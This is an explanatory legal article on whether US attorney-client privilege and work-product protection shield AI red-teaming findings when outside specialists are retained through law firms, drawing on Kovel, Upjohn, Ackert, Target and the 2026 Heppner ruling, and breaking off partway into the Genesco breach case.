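# Retaining Outside AI Safety Specialists Through Lawyers to Obtain Legal Privilege

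## What it means to retain an AI safety specialist through a lawyer

Companies that build or deploy AI systems often pay outside specialists to try to make the systems fail or misbehave, a practice called red teaming, and to write down what they find. In the United States, some companies have a law firm do the hiring, so that they can later refuse to give the findings to an opponent in court. Lawyers have long hired accountants, engineers and data breach investigators in the same way, and most court decisions on such arrangements come from those fields.

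Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. It asks an outside law firm what legal claims the chatbot's answers could lead to. To answer, the firm needs to know how the chatbot behaves, so it hires an AI safety specialist and signs the engagement letter. The specialist spends some weeks trying to make the chatbot fail, then reports to the firm. The firm applies the law to the findings and advises the company on its risks and on what to change.

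Under a direct contract, the company's own safety or product team signs the statement of work (the contract document listing what a consultant will do and deliver). The report goes to that team, and engineers use it to repair the model. The prompts, logs and failures may be the same as when a lawyer retains the specialist, but who asked for the work, why, and where the report went are different. American courts look at those differences when they decide whether an opponent may see the report. A lawyer's name on the contract does not guarantee protection. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke warn in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that courts do not shield routine work merely because an attorney took part in it.

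### Why companies want it

Eichen and his co-authors, lawyers who advise companies on AI, openly explain why a company would retain a specialist this way. Red teaming done properly leaves a long paper trail of messages between testers, records of each step, attempted fixes, and conclusions. A plaintiff who blames the system for an injury will search these records for proof that the company knew of the flaw. That proof is most damaging when the company cannot show that it acted on what it found. A company that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to write less down. Legal protection is meant to remove that reason, but it also deprives the plaintiff of what may be the best evidence of what the company knew and when.

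At least one large law firm, DLA Piper, sells this arrangement, under the name "legal red teaming". This description comes from the firm's own marketing, though Bloomberg Law has separately reported that DLA Piper and other big law firms are putting resources into stress-testing AI models for corporate clients.

*Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the firm, describes the method. Lawyers first list the areas of law that a system could breach. For a shopping assistant, the list includes consumer protection and product liability but mostly not insurance law. The lawyers then write prompts meant to draw out risky answers and follow up on the replies, asking the same thing in different ways. Blair and colleagues compare this to a deposition, in which a witness is questioned under oath before trial. The lawyers score each answer from 1, for minimal risk,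 to 5, for critical risk. An AI tool then generates thousands of variations on the prompts that worked. Another model, which the firm has trained on the lawyers' scores, grades the replies, and lawyers check a sample.

A year later, DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) claimed that the firm had tested a virtual shopping assistant, chatbots for patients and physicians, and a company-wide assistant, for clients among the Fortune 100 and 500. It also described an alliance with Scale AI, an outside AI company, to combine the lawyers' probing with technical attacks in a single engagement.

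DLA Piper's October 2025 brochure, *Legal red teaming for retail companies*, shows the motive most plainly. The firm, which employs both lawyers and technologists, offers to test and repair a chatbot "without creating a potentially problematic regulatory or litigation record". It can then run a separate final test for a report to the public or to a regulator. Readers of that report would learn how the repaired chatbot performs, but perhaps not what the earlier tests found. The firm is inconsistent about whether privilege applies. In some places it offers testing and audits "under privilege" without qualification, and in another it claims only "a strong argument" for that protection. It also sells the same testing as a way to protect the client's brand and improve the shopping experience, and an opponent's lawyer could quote those lines to argue that the work had a business purpose.

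### Discovery and the two grounds for refusing

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents and testimony from the other. In federal court, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, part of *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, lets each party seek discovery of any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. A red-team report on the chatbot that a plaintiff blames would easily qualify.

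A company that wants to withhold the report must claim protection openly and describe the document well enough for the other side to judge the claim, without revealing its protected contents. The plaintiff therefore learns at least that the document exists. U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, lists Rule 26 among the rules amended effective December 1, 2025. The current rule also requires the parties to state early, in their discovery plan, their views on when and how they will provide these descriptions.

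There are two grounds for refusing disclosure. Attorney-client privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications between client and lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. Work-product protection shields material prepared in anticipation of litigation. The fullest comparison of the two in a neighboring field, cybersecurity, is the *Commentary on Application of Attorney-Client Privilege and Work-Product Protection* (2020), written by a working group of The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute. It compares them as follows:

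| | Attorney-client privilege | Work-product protection |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Confidential communications made mainly to obtain or give legal advice | Documents and other tangible things that a party, its lawyer or its consultant prepared because of expected litigation |
| When it begins | When the company seeks legal advice; no lawsuit need be in sight | When the company has more than a speculative reason to expect a suit |
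| Whether an opponent's need can overcome it | No | Yes for factual material; almost never for a lawyer's thinking |
| How the company loses it | By disclosure to almost any outsider, or to employees who have no need to know | By disclosure to an adversary, or to someone who serves as a conduit to one |
| Which law a federal court applies | Federal common law, or state law where the claim rests on state law | Rule 26(b)(3) |

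For AI safety work, the row on timing matters most. Much testing takes place before release, when nobody has been harmed or has threatened to sue. Courts disagree about how real the prospect of a suit must be. The Sedona Conference lists a claimant's intention to sue, the hiring of outside counsel and an internal order to preserve documents as signs of that prospect. One tax decision it cites, *United States v. Roxworthy* (2006), might help developers. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit accepted that a company expected a dispute over a tax loss because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) often litigated such losses, although the IRS did not yet know that the company would claim this one. A developer could similarly argue that it expects a suit because suits over a certain kind of chatbot failure have become so common, but it is unclear whether a court would accept that argument.

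Until then, a company has to rely mostly on the privilege. The nearest analogue is the penetration test, in which security experts break into a company's network before a real intruder does. If a security team or vendor runs the test as part of ordinary IT work, and not to assist an attorney, The Sedona Conference expects no privilege. If the test informs a legal assessment, such as whether the company meets its security duties, the results may be privileged. These are predictions from general principles, because few courts had ruled on cybersecurity documents when they were made. They apply quite well to AI, because a pre-release red-team exercise also mixes engineering and legal aims and takes place when there is no plaintiff.

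A developer may also lose the privilege by passing a red-team report to a business partner or circulating it to staff with no part in the legal problem. Showing the report to a government agency may have the same effect, since many courts hold that a company can't waive protection for a regulator alone. The waiver can extend to documents the developer withheld. For disclosures in federal proceedings or to federal agencies, it extends to them only if the developer waived intentionally, the disclosed and withheld documents concern the same subject, and fairness requires a court to consider them together. A developer that quotes one reassuring test result in court while withholding the others risks losing protection for those results under this rule.

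Privilege rules also vary by state, and suits over harm from a chatbot will often rest on state law. Most states follow the general rule about the purpose of a communication, but California courts look at the dominant purpose of the whole relationship between lawyer and client, which favors the company. Illinois and a few other states treat only a company's upper-level management as the client. An engineer's exchange with the lawyers about a test may therefore be privileged in one state but not in another.

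### Documents and experts under Rule 26

Rule 26(b)(3) protects material that a party's consultant prepares for litigation, so a specialist's report can be protected even if no lawyer wrote any of it. An opponent can still obtain the report by showing a substantial need for it to prepare the case and no way to get its substantial equivalent without undue hardship. If the court orders the report disclosed, it must still protect against disclosure of the mental impressions, conclusions, opinions and legal theories of the party's attorney or other representative.

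A court would probably treat the parts of a red-team file differently under this rule. Logs of prompts and replies are largely factual, and a court could order the company to produce them. That would depend largely on whether the plaintiff could repeat the test. Anyone can question a public chatbot and make new logs, but if the company has since replaced the version that caused the harm, it may be impossible to recreate the old ones. The law firm's memo on what the replies mean for liability is opinion work product, meaning work product that reveals a lawyer's thinking, and courts almost never order its disclosure. The specialist's own conclusions fall between the logs and the memo, though the words "other representative" help the company argue that they are protected.

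Rule 26(b)(4)(D) limits questioning of the specialist. Ordinarily, a party may not use depositions or written questions to discover what an expert knows or thinks if the other side retained that expert in anticipation of litigation or to prepare for trial and does not expect to call the expert as a witness. Apart from a provision on medical examinations, the only exception requires the party to show exceptional circumstances that make it impracticable to get facts or opinions on the same subject elsewhere. The most likely such circumstance is again that a model version is no longer available. A party that makes this showing must normally pay the expert a reasonable fee and bear a fair portion of what the expert's work cost the other side.

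This rule gives strong protection, but only once a lawsuit is expected. It does not cover a specialist whom the law firm hired before the model's release, when no suit was anticipated. The company also loses the protection if it calls the specialist to testify. An expert retained to testify must sign a report containing every opinion they will give, the reasons for it and the facts or data they considered, and the opponent may then take their deposition. The company therefore cannot have its specialist tell a jury that the model was safe while withholding the data behind that opinion.

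### Two tests for work with mixed aims

Safety testing nearly always serves the product as well as the lawyers, and courts need some way to sort the mixture.

Most courts apply the primary-purpose test to attorney-client privilege. A communication with both legal and business aims is protected only if the legal aim was the main one. If a law firm has a specialist check whether a hiring tool treats applicants differently by race or sex, so that the firm can advise on antidiscrimination law, the specialist's report has a good claim to privilege. The claim would be poor if the specialist had instead measured how accurately the tool ranks résumés to help the product team plan the next version, even with the same law firm on the cover page. Courts scrutinize claims involving in-house lawyers more closely because those lawyers often give business advice too, which is one reason companies retain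 specialists through an outside firm.

Whether a document is protected as work product usually depends on why it was created. A document loses protection if the company would have prepared it in much the same form without any litigation. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit stated roughly this rule in *United States v. Adlman* (1998). For example, a developer might red-team every model before release. If a user's family threatens to sue over a conversation with the chatbot and the developer's lawyers commission the next scheduled test, the report isn't protected, because the test would have happened anyway. A technical reconstruction of the disputed conversation would pass this test, because nobody would have ordered it without the threat. The Fifth Circuit is stricter and requires that the primary motive for creating the document was to help with possible litigation.

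The more regularly an AI developer tests its models, the harder it becomes to argue that any particular test happened because of a lawsuit. A public promise to test every model before release would make that argument even harder. A careful developer may therefore have less work-product protection than one that tests only when someone threatens to sue.

### Upjohn: why the facts stay open to discovery

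Neither protection lets a company keep silent about how its model behaves. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976 accountants discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, had paid foreign officials to secure government business. Upjohn's general counsel and outside lawyers sent a confidential questionnaire to the company's foreign managers, then interviewed them and about 33 other officers and employees. The company disclosed questionable payments in a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission and sent a copy to the IRS, which demanded the questionnaires and interview notes.

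The appeals court limited the privilege to the senior people who direct the company's response to legal advice, because it feared that a wider privilege would create a broad "zone of silence" over corporate affairs. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that lower-level employees can cause serious legal trouble for a company and often have the facts that its lawyers need.

The Court answered the worry about silence by explaining that the privilege protects communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts. An employee cannot be forced to reveal what he or she told the lawyer, but also cannot withhold a relevant fact merely because the lawyer has heard it. The IRS was free to question Upjohn's staff, had a list of their names, and had already interviewed about 25 of them. Taking the lawyers' files would have been more convenient, but the Court did not consider that enough to override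 the privilege.

In an AI case, a company may withhold the specialist's report, but its engineer must still say under oath what the model does. A plaintiff's lawyer may ask whether the chatbot ever recommends a dose above the safe limit, but not what the specialist told the law firm.

The comparison with Upjohn is imperfect because Upjohn's employees knew the facts before they told the lawyers. In red-teaming, the specialist discovers the finding and tells the law firm, and the engineer may learn of it only from the firm. Eichen and colleagues think the engineer must answer even then. The Court's insistence on facts within a witness's knowledge tends to support this view. But the company could cite the Court's observation that the privilege puts the adversary in no worse position than if the communications had never taken place, and argue that without the specialist's work the engineer might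 have known nothing to disclose.

In practice, withholding the specialist's report also probably puts an opponent at a greater disadvantage than the IRS faced. The IRS knew whom to question and about what, but a plaintiff who does not know of a model's failure may never ask the right question. A language model accepts an endless variety of inputs, and a specialist may need weeks to find the few that make it fail. The plaintiff can repeat that search, at some expense, if the chatbot is public, but not if the model is unreleased or retired.

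Some litigants make the opposite mistake and think the distinction entitles them to the lawyer's own files. In *Johnson v. Larimer County Sheriff John Feyen*, a September 2025 federal case in Colorado, a former deputy sheriff cited the passage when she sought notes from the county lawyer who had investigated her disability claim. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025), a law-firm note, treats this as a misreading. *Upjohn* gives such notes strong protection. Thomas's notes recorded his own thoughts about the interviews along with the answers, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the ordinary showing of substantial need and undue hardship was not enough to compel their disclosure, but left open whether any showing would be.

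The decision leaves companies planning a test with some uncertainty. The Court warned that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all", but it decided only the case before it and declined to lay down general rules. The communications it protected also came from Upjohn's own employees. Whether an outside specialist's exchanges with the lawyers qualify depends on an older tax case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961).

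## United States v. Kovel: when an outside expert counts as part of the lawyer's team

Kovel, a former federal tax agent with accounting skills, had worked since 1943 for Kamerman & Kamerman, a law firm that specialized in tax. In September 1961 prosecutors called him to testify before a New York grand jury that was investigating one of the firm's clients, Hopps, for suspected income tax violations. Kovel admitted receiving a statement of Hopps's assets and liabilities, but he refused to say why Hopps had sent it or whether the two had discussed the tax treatment of a company sale. The trial judge told him he had no privilege because he was not a lawyer, held him in contempt and sentenced him to a year in prison.

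In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), Judge Friendly, writing for the Second Circuit, rejected both Kovel's argument that everything a client tells a law firm's employee is privileged and the government's argument that nothing a client tells an accountant is. He reasoned that lawyers can't work without secretaries, clerks and other helpers, so the privilege has to reach some people who are not lawyers. But a law firm should not be able to make privileged whatever clients tell accountants, scientists or investigators working "under their own steam" just by putting them on its payroll.

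### The interpreter and the five conditions

To find the line between these, Friendly imagined a client who speaks only a foreign language. The lawyer might send the client to an interpreter for a literal translation, or have an employee who knows the language better sit in. The client might bring someone along to help. Or the lawyer might send the client to someone who speaks the language and ask that person to interview the client and summarize the situation, perhaps drawing on their own knowledge. Friendly saw no good reason to protect some of these conversations and not others. He reasoned that accounting can be as hard for a lawyer to follow as a foreign language, so an accountant can do the interpreter's job.

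McGuireWoods' *The Critical Kovel Doctrine Started With a Goofy Analogy* (2025) explains why he needed the comparison. Courts read the privilege narrowly, and normally the only helpers of a client who fall inside it are those the client needs in order to communicate with the lawyer, usually translators or interpreters. Lawyers now call the hiring of a non-lawyer expert on these terms a Kovel arrangement. Friendly did not number his conditions, but they come to five:

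1. The client is seeking legal advice from the lawyer.
2. The client, the lawyer and the expert keep their communications confidential.
3. The expert's help is "necessary, or at least highly useful" for the client and lawyer to consult effectively.
4. If the client talks to the expert without the lawyer present, the lawyer has engaged the expert and told the client to do so, and the expert is to interpret what the client says for the lawyer.
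5. The client wants the lawyer's advice and not the expert's own. If the client wants only an accounting service, or wants the accountant's advice, there is no privilege.

Privilege also depends on whom the client consults first. A client who consults their own accountant and later goes to a lawyer about the same problem has no privilege for the earlier conversations. Friendly conceded that this might seem arbitrary but thought it unavoidable because the law gives accountants no privilege of their own. An AI developer that commissions a red-team exercise, dislikes the results and then calls its lawyers is in the same position.

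The last condition causes the most trouble for AI safety work. A company that pays a specialist to attack its chatbot usually wants to know how to fix it, which is the specialist's advice rather than the lawyer's. In 2021, a federal court in Washington, D.C., applied this condition when it ordered Clark Hill, a law firm that had been hacked, to hand over a consultant's report.

The Second Circuit set aside Kovel's contempt judgment without deciding whether he had a privilege. The record did not show why Hopps had been talking to Kovel rather than to the lawyer, so the court sent the case back for the trial judge to find out. Later accounts sometimes overstate Kovel's victory. For instance, Magistrate Judge Netburn (2015) wrote in *Scott v. Chipotle Mexican Grill, Inc.* that the appeals court had held that Kovel was within his rights to refuse to answer.

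The Second Circuit also said that a witness who claims the privilege must tell the judge enough about the circumstances for the judge to rule on the claim. A company that withholds a specialist's findings should therefore expect to explain who hired the specialist and why.

### Ackert: information the client did not have

In 1989 the investment bank Goldman Sachs proposed a deal to Paramount that was expected to produce large capital losses. Paramount could use these to offset its gains from selling a subsidiary and so pay less tax. David Ackert, one of the bankers, helped present the idea. Paramount's tax lawyer, Eugene Meyers, later contacted Ackert several times to learn more about the transaction so he could advise the company. Paramount eventually made the investment through another bank and paid Goldman Sachs $1.5 million for its services. In 1996 the IRS, which was auditing Paramount,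 summoned Ackert to testify, and Paramount claimed privilege over his conversations with Meyers.

A magistrate judge sided with Paramount, but in *United States v. Ackert* (1999), Judge Leval reversed that ruling for the Second Circuit. He assumed that Meyers had approached Ackert in order to give better legal advice, and that the conversations had helped Meyers considerably. He held that they were still not privileged, because the privilege covers communications between client and lawyer, and a lawyer's conversation with somebody else does not become privileged because it proves important to the advice. *Kovel* did not apply because Meyers had not asked Ackert to translate or interpret anything Paramount had told him, but had wanted information that Paramount did not have.

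The distinction follows from the purpose of the privilege, which is to encourage clients to tell their lawyers everything. An interpreter hears what the client confides and passes it on to the lawyer. If an opponent could question the interpreter about it, clients would confide less. Someone who brings the lawyer facts from elsewhere usually isn't passing on anything the client confided, so questioning that person discourages clients much less.

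Suppose the chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines has been in use for three months, and the company has kept logs of its conversations. The lawyers cannot tell from the logs whether a dangerous answer came from the language model, the company's instructions to it or an outdated document that the system looked up. They hire a specialist, who reads the logs, talks to the engineers and explains what happened. This is much the role Friendly had in mind for the accountant. The explanation therefore has a good claim to privilege, but the logs do not, because the company made them in the course of business before any lawyer asked for them.

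Now suppose the lawyers ask the specialist to find out whether anyone can get the chatbot to recommend a lethal dose, and after two weeks the specialist finds a way. Nobody at the company knew about it, so the specialist had nothing to translate, and an opponent would compare the specialist with Ackert. Companies pay for red teaming to learn what they do not already know about their systems. If courts apply Ackert strictly, the claim to privilege over a test's results gets weaker as the test discovers more.

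Many engagements fall between these examples. An engineer may report that the chatbot once gave a wrong dose, and the specialist may rerun that conversation with small changes to work out why. The new runs produce new data, but their purpose is to explain something the client reported. A specialist may also need confidential material from the company before testing, such as design documents and past complaints. Those exchanges contain the client's confidences, and a court could protect them while ordering the company to hand over the test results.

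### Can a lawyer advise on compliance without new tests?

Companies have a serious argument against a rule that protects only translation. Suppose a lawyer has to say whether a hiring tool breaks antidiscrimination law, but nobody has measured how the tool treats different groups. The client cannot supply those facts, however candid it is, so somebody must test the tool before the lawyer can give advice. Under a translation-only rule, the client could not get confidential advice on the question it most needs answered.

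Paramount made nearly the same argument, that Meyers could not have advised it without talking to Ackert, and lost. Still, Ackert was a banker trying to sell Paramount an investment, and Meyers had not hired him. A specialist under contract to the law firm, bound to confidentiality and working to the lawyers' instructions, looks much more like part of the lawyer's team. Leval called Ackert an independent investment banker and left open whether Paramount could still claim privilege for particular questions. But his main reason was that Ackert gave Meyers new information instead of translating information from Paramount, and a signed engagement letter does not change which of those a specialist is doing.

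The Connecticut Supreme Court accepted something close to the companies' reply in *Olson v. Accessory Controls & Equipment Corp.* (2000). *Expert's Report Protected* (Shanoff, 2000) reports that state officials inspected the company's factory and noted only two concerns about hazardous waste, but the state then issued an order covering waste handling across the whole site. The company promptly hired a lawyer, who retained an environmental consulting firm to help respond. William Olson, a former operations manager who was suing the company, wanted to use the firm's communications with the lawyer. In a unanimous opinion by Justice Katz, the court held that the privilege covered the consultant's report (*Attorney Client Privilege Covers Consultants*, The Connecticut Law Tribune, 2000).

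This is the most helpful decision for a company that needs tests to obey the law. But the state had already issued an order, so the lawyer had a definite legal task, whereas a developer testing a model before release may have only a general worry about liability. The decision is also unusual. McGuireWoods' *Report by Outside Environmental Consultant Found to be Protected by the Attorney-Client* (2001) points out that the Connecticut court cited many cases in which environmental consultants' reports were not privileged.

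An older California case, *City & County of S. F. v. Superior Court* (Traynor, 1951), offers a different argument. James Hession sued San Francisco and a railroad company, claiming concussion, nerve damage and nervous shock, and his lawyers had a physician examine him twice. In *S. F. Unified Sch. Dist. v. Superior Court*, the California Supreme Court later summarized the outcome, saying that the attorney-client privilege can stop a physician from revealing the results if the client's lawyers sent the client to be examined, not for advice or treatment. The court treated the information as the client's own communication, which the physician, as an agent, passed to the lawyer.

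This reasoning seems to protect new information, because an examination can reveal things the patient didn't know. A developer could argue that it hands its model to the specialist much as Hession presented himself to the physician, and that the specialist reports the model's condition to the lawyer. The argument has some support in Kovel, because Friendly cited the 1951 decision in his last footnote as generally in accord with his analysis. The distinction between examination and treatment would also suit AI work well, because a specialist who only diagnoses the model for the lawyers would have a better claim than one who also repairs it. The weak point is that a patient is the client, while a model is a product the client owns, so a judge might well think that testing it is more like testing the soil on a company's land.

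Magistrate Judge Go (1994) considered soil testing in *United States Postal Service v. Phelps Dodge Refining Corp*. The Postal Service had bought a contaminated property and accused the sellers of failing to remove toxic waste as their contract required. The sellers had hired one engineering firm to study the soil and oversee the cleanup, and later a second to plan further work. Go refused to treat either firm as the lawyers' agent. The engineers had gathered their own evidence from the site rather than relying on what the client confided, so neither their data nor the opinions they based on it were privileged. She could think of few if any circumstances in which the privilege would cover a scientist or engineer hired to gather data.

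If other judges adopted that last remark, hardly any red-team results would be privileged. But the remark went further than the case required, because the sellers had hired the engineers themselves, rather than through their lawyers, to get a cleanup plan that the state's environmental regulator would accept. The question would be harder if a law firm had retained a specialist solely to support legal advice. Go's ruling does not bind other judges, but it rests on the same ground as the later ruling in Ackert, which binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont on questions of federal privilege law.

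*Scott v. Chipotle* is a closer test of the lawyer's role, because the law firm did choose the expert. Employees were suing the restaurant chain over unpaid overtime. Chipotle's outside firm had hired a human resources consultant, Cinda Daggett, to study what four "apprentices" did all day, and she had addressed her report to the firm. Netburn ordered Chipotle to produce the report. The firm had already advised Chipotle on how to classify apprentices in February 2011, almost nine months before the report, and Chipotle could not point to any written legal advice that followed it. Emails setting up Daggett's interviews did not mention lawyers or confidentiality. The firm's lawyers could have interviewed the apprentices themselves, and Chipotle's own staff could have done the study.

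Outten & Golden, an employment law firm, reported that Netburn later declined to set aside this part of her order. McGuireWoods' *Southern District of New York Reiterates its Narrow View of Privilege Protection* places the ruling in a long line of decisions in which the same court read privilege narrowly.

Some of these facts would not recur in an AI case, because few law firms could find a model's hidden failures without technical help. Netburn suggested that Chipotle might have succeeded by showing that its lawyers had hired Daggett, as their agent, to get a particular kind of information they could not get otherwise. A developer's lawyer would quote that sentence, but the opponent would quote the next, where she relied on an earlier ruling against consultants who had supplied expert information rather than interpreted scientific concepts. She also discussed *Ravenell v. Avis Budget Group*,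 a 2012 case in which an outside company had sorted employees' questionnaire answers and assessed whether certain employees were exempt from overtime rules, and the court refused protection. An auditor who scores an AI system against a statute's requirements does something quite similar.

The case with the most similar technology is *FTC v. TRW* (1980), from the federal appeals court in Washington. TRW had hired a consultant to study its complex computerized credit reporting system. As Go describes the decision, the court thought the privilege might cover such a study, but TRW had not provided enough facts to establish this with reasonable certainty. The court placed the claim at "an outer and indistinct boundary" of the privilege. Explaining to lawyers how an existing system works is close to translation, but the claim still failed for lack of proof. A company with a similar claim about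 an AI model would need records from the time of the engagement showing what the lawyers needed to understand and why they could not understand it alone.

Other courts have applied the privilege to a wider range of outside helpers. McGuireWoods quotes a decision that extended it to an investment bank that was helping a company called Crane buy patents. That court still required the help to be nearly indispensable or to serve some specialized purpose in communications between lawyer and client. A New York court extended Kovel to public relations consultants in 2003, though other judges have treated that ruling as an outlier. Netburn cites another decision that lists investigators alongside accountants as possible agents of a lawyer. Investigators find new facts, so including them is hard to reconcile with a rule that protects only translation.

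Under existing decisions, a developer sued under federal law in New York would probably have to hand over the results of new tests unless something other than the privilege protected them. It would have a better chance of withholding the specialist's explanations of what its engineers had said. The developer might do better in an injury suit under Connecticut law, where Olson would be the leading case.

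Remediation work has a weaker claim to privilege almost everywhere. The law firm King & Spalding describes *In re Grand Jury Matter* (1992), in which a consultant prepared a waste management plan to bring a company into compliance. The court classified the consultant's documents as business advice and refused both privilege and work-product protection. A specialist's plan for retraining a chatbot or adding filters would risk the same treatment, even if the company's aim was to comply with the law.

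Work-product protection avoids the interpreter problem because it does not depend on whether the information came from the client. In *Valley Forge Insurance Company v. Hartford Iron & Metal* (2017), Magistrate Judge Collins found that attorney-client privilege did not cover a metal company's communications with two environmental contractors, but that work-product protection covered some of them. The sellers in the Postal Service case had given up their work-product claim before Go ruled. Work product is also the main ground for protection in disputes over AI tests that lawyers commission for copyright suits. For a test before release, when no suit is in prospect, the developer can rely only on *Kovel*.

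### Heppner: when the outside helper is an AI system

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. Prosecutors later charged him with defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. Before the indictment, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out what he might argue in his defense. He had already hired lawyers, but they had not told him to. The FBI seized his devices when it arrested him, and his lawyers claimed protection for about 31 documents recording the exchanges. They argued that he had put information from his lawyers into Claude, made the documents in order to talk to his lawyers, and then shared the contents with them.

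In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled for the government from the bench on February 10 and gave his reasons a week later. Heppner's exchanges with Claude were not communications between client and lawyer, because Claude is not a lawyer. They were not confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' inputs and Claude's replies, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Heppner also had not sought legal advice from Claude, and sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. The work-product doctrine did not protect the documents because his lawyers had not asked for them and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

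Rakoff found the question of purpose closer than the others. Citing Kovel, he wrote that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, the chatbot "might arguably" have functioned like a highly trained professional who acts as a lawyer's agent within the privilege. National Law Review's *The Intersection of AI and Attorney-Client Privilege* reports that the court rejected an argument based on Kovel, but Rakoff left open what would happen if lawyers had directed the work, because Heppner had acted on his own.

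Commentators differ on how much the remark helps. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* suggests that Kovel may be the best available way to protect AI work that lawyers direct, provided the direction is genuine and documented. JD Supra's *AI, Privilege & Work Product* considers the point unsettled and notes that Ackert may be an obstacle. A chatbot that summarizes a client's own records resembles an interpreter, but one that proposes a new defense gives the client something it did not have. *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado ruling from the next month, does not resolve this. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that tracks such decisions, lists it as a work-product ruling about a person representing himself.

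The part of Heppner about confidentiality may matter sooner for AI safety specialists. Rakoff added that even if some of what Heppner typed had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have with any other outsider. Rakoff relied heavily on a privacy policy that reserved broad rights to use and disclose what people typed. Specialists now use AI models to write test prompts and grade the replies, as DLA Piper does. If a specialist pastes a lawyer's confidential memo into a public chatbot with similar terms, an opponent can argue that the client has lost the privilege in that memo. The same argument could arise when a company tests a product built on another developer's model, because the prompts and replies may pass through that developer's servers. The answer would probably depend on the contract, and a business agreement that forbids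 such use and disclosure would give the company a much better reply.

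## Target: two investigations, one of them protected

*Kovel* matters less after a data breach than before a product's release. Customers and banks may sue within days, so the company can claim work-product protection. But it would have had to find out what happened even if nobody had sued, which can defeat the claim. Target, the American retail chain, dealt with this by running two investigations at once. It gave its opponents the results of one and withheld the records of the other.

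### The breach and the two Verizon teams

On December 12, 2013, the Justice Department alerted Target to suspicious activity on payment cards used in its stores. Target hired outside forensic experts two days later and announced the breach on December 19, as its chief financial officer, John Mulligan, told the Senate in *Privacy in the Digital Age* (2014). The thieves had taken payment card data from about 40 million customers and contact details from up to 70 million. Target had reported $248 million in costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

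Consumers filed class actions soon after the announcement. Banks also sued, in a class of about 9,000 according to the law firm Reed Smith (2015). It was the banks that tried to get the records of Target's investigation.

Target set up a Data Breach Task Force at its lawyers' request, and the task force began work in early January 2014. Timothy Baer, Target's chief legal officer, said its job was to coordinate work for the lawyers so that they could advise and defend the company. JD Supra's *Is Your Privilege On Target?* adds that Baer co-chaired the task force. Target's outside lawyers also engaged a team from Verizon Business Network Services to help them give legal advice, including on the lawsuits and regulatory inquiries they expected. The law firm Ropes & Gray was a party to an engagement letter with Verizon.

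Another Verizon team investigated the same breach for several payment card brands. Its job was to find out how the thieves got in, so that the brands and Target could respond. The two teams did not discuss the substance of the lawyers' investigation with each other. Target claimed protection only for the work of its task force and of the Verizon team its lawyers had hired.

### What the judge protected

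The banks challenged 370 entries on Target's privilege log, the list of items it was withholding. They argued that Target would have had to investigate and repair the breach anyway, to keep its customers and prevent another attack. Magistrate Judge Keyes of the federal court in Minnesota privately read the examples the banks had singled out (*In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, 2015). He ruled only on those and left the parties to apply his reasoning to the rest.

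Keyes upheld most of Target's claims. He found that both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection covered one group of task force emails, because Baer's declaration showed that the task force had focused on informing the lawyers rather than repairing the breach. He also protected several exchanges in which Target staff had sought legal advice from an in-house lawyer. He never directly addressed the argument that Target would have investigated anyway. But Target could show that an ordinary investigation had taken place, which made it easier to believe that the task force had a different purpose.

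Target had already given the banks material from the business-side investigation: documents, forensic images (exact copies of computer drives) and the report by the Verizon team that worked for the card brands. Two emails had only work-product protection. Keyes held that the banks had shown neither substantial need for them nor undue hardship, because the banks could use the material they had to learn how the breach occurred and how Target responded.

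This reasoning formally applied only to those two emails, because an opponent's need cannot overcome attorney-client privilege. In practice it probably influenced the ruling more broadly, since a judge is likely to be more comfortable upholding secrecy when the other side already has an independent account of what went wrong.

Target did have to hand over emails in which its chief executive updated the board of directors on the company's business interests after the breach. The emails contained no legal advice or requests for it, and nothing in Target's declarations connected them with litigation. Keyes gave Target three days to produce them without redactions. The head of an AI company who writes to the board about a chatbot's dangerous answers should expect the same result, even if a privileged investigation is under way.

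Keyes's order protected only emails, although lawyers often cite it as protection for a consultant's report. He did not rule on a final report by the lawyers' Verizon team. The law firm Hogan Lovells pointed out that he also did not name the test he used to decide whether a communication had enough of a legal purpose. A developer could cite *Target* to support separating two inquiries, but it is weaker authority for withholding a specialist's finished report.

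Target's legal work and repair work may also not have been cleanly separated. A month before the ruling, KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, published findings from a confidential Verizon report that Target had reportedly commissioned "in anticipation of litigation" with banks. The report also advised Target on improving its security. Target would neither confirm nor deny that the report was authentic, and KrebsOnSecurity did not identify which Verizon team had written it. If it was the team working for the lawyers, the banks had a fair argument that the team's work also served the business.

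### Genesco, an earlier case

Ropes & Gray had already advised on a similar arrangement at Genesco, a retailer whose customers' card data was stolen in 2009 and 2010. Genesco hired Trustwave, an investigator approved by the card industry's standards council. Visa used Trustwave's report to charge Genesco's banks more than $13 million. The banks passed the charge on to Genesco, which sued Visa. Meanwhile, Genesco's general counsel, Roger Sisson, had retained another firm, Stroz Friedberg, to help the lawyers with their own investigation.

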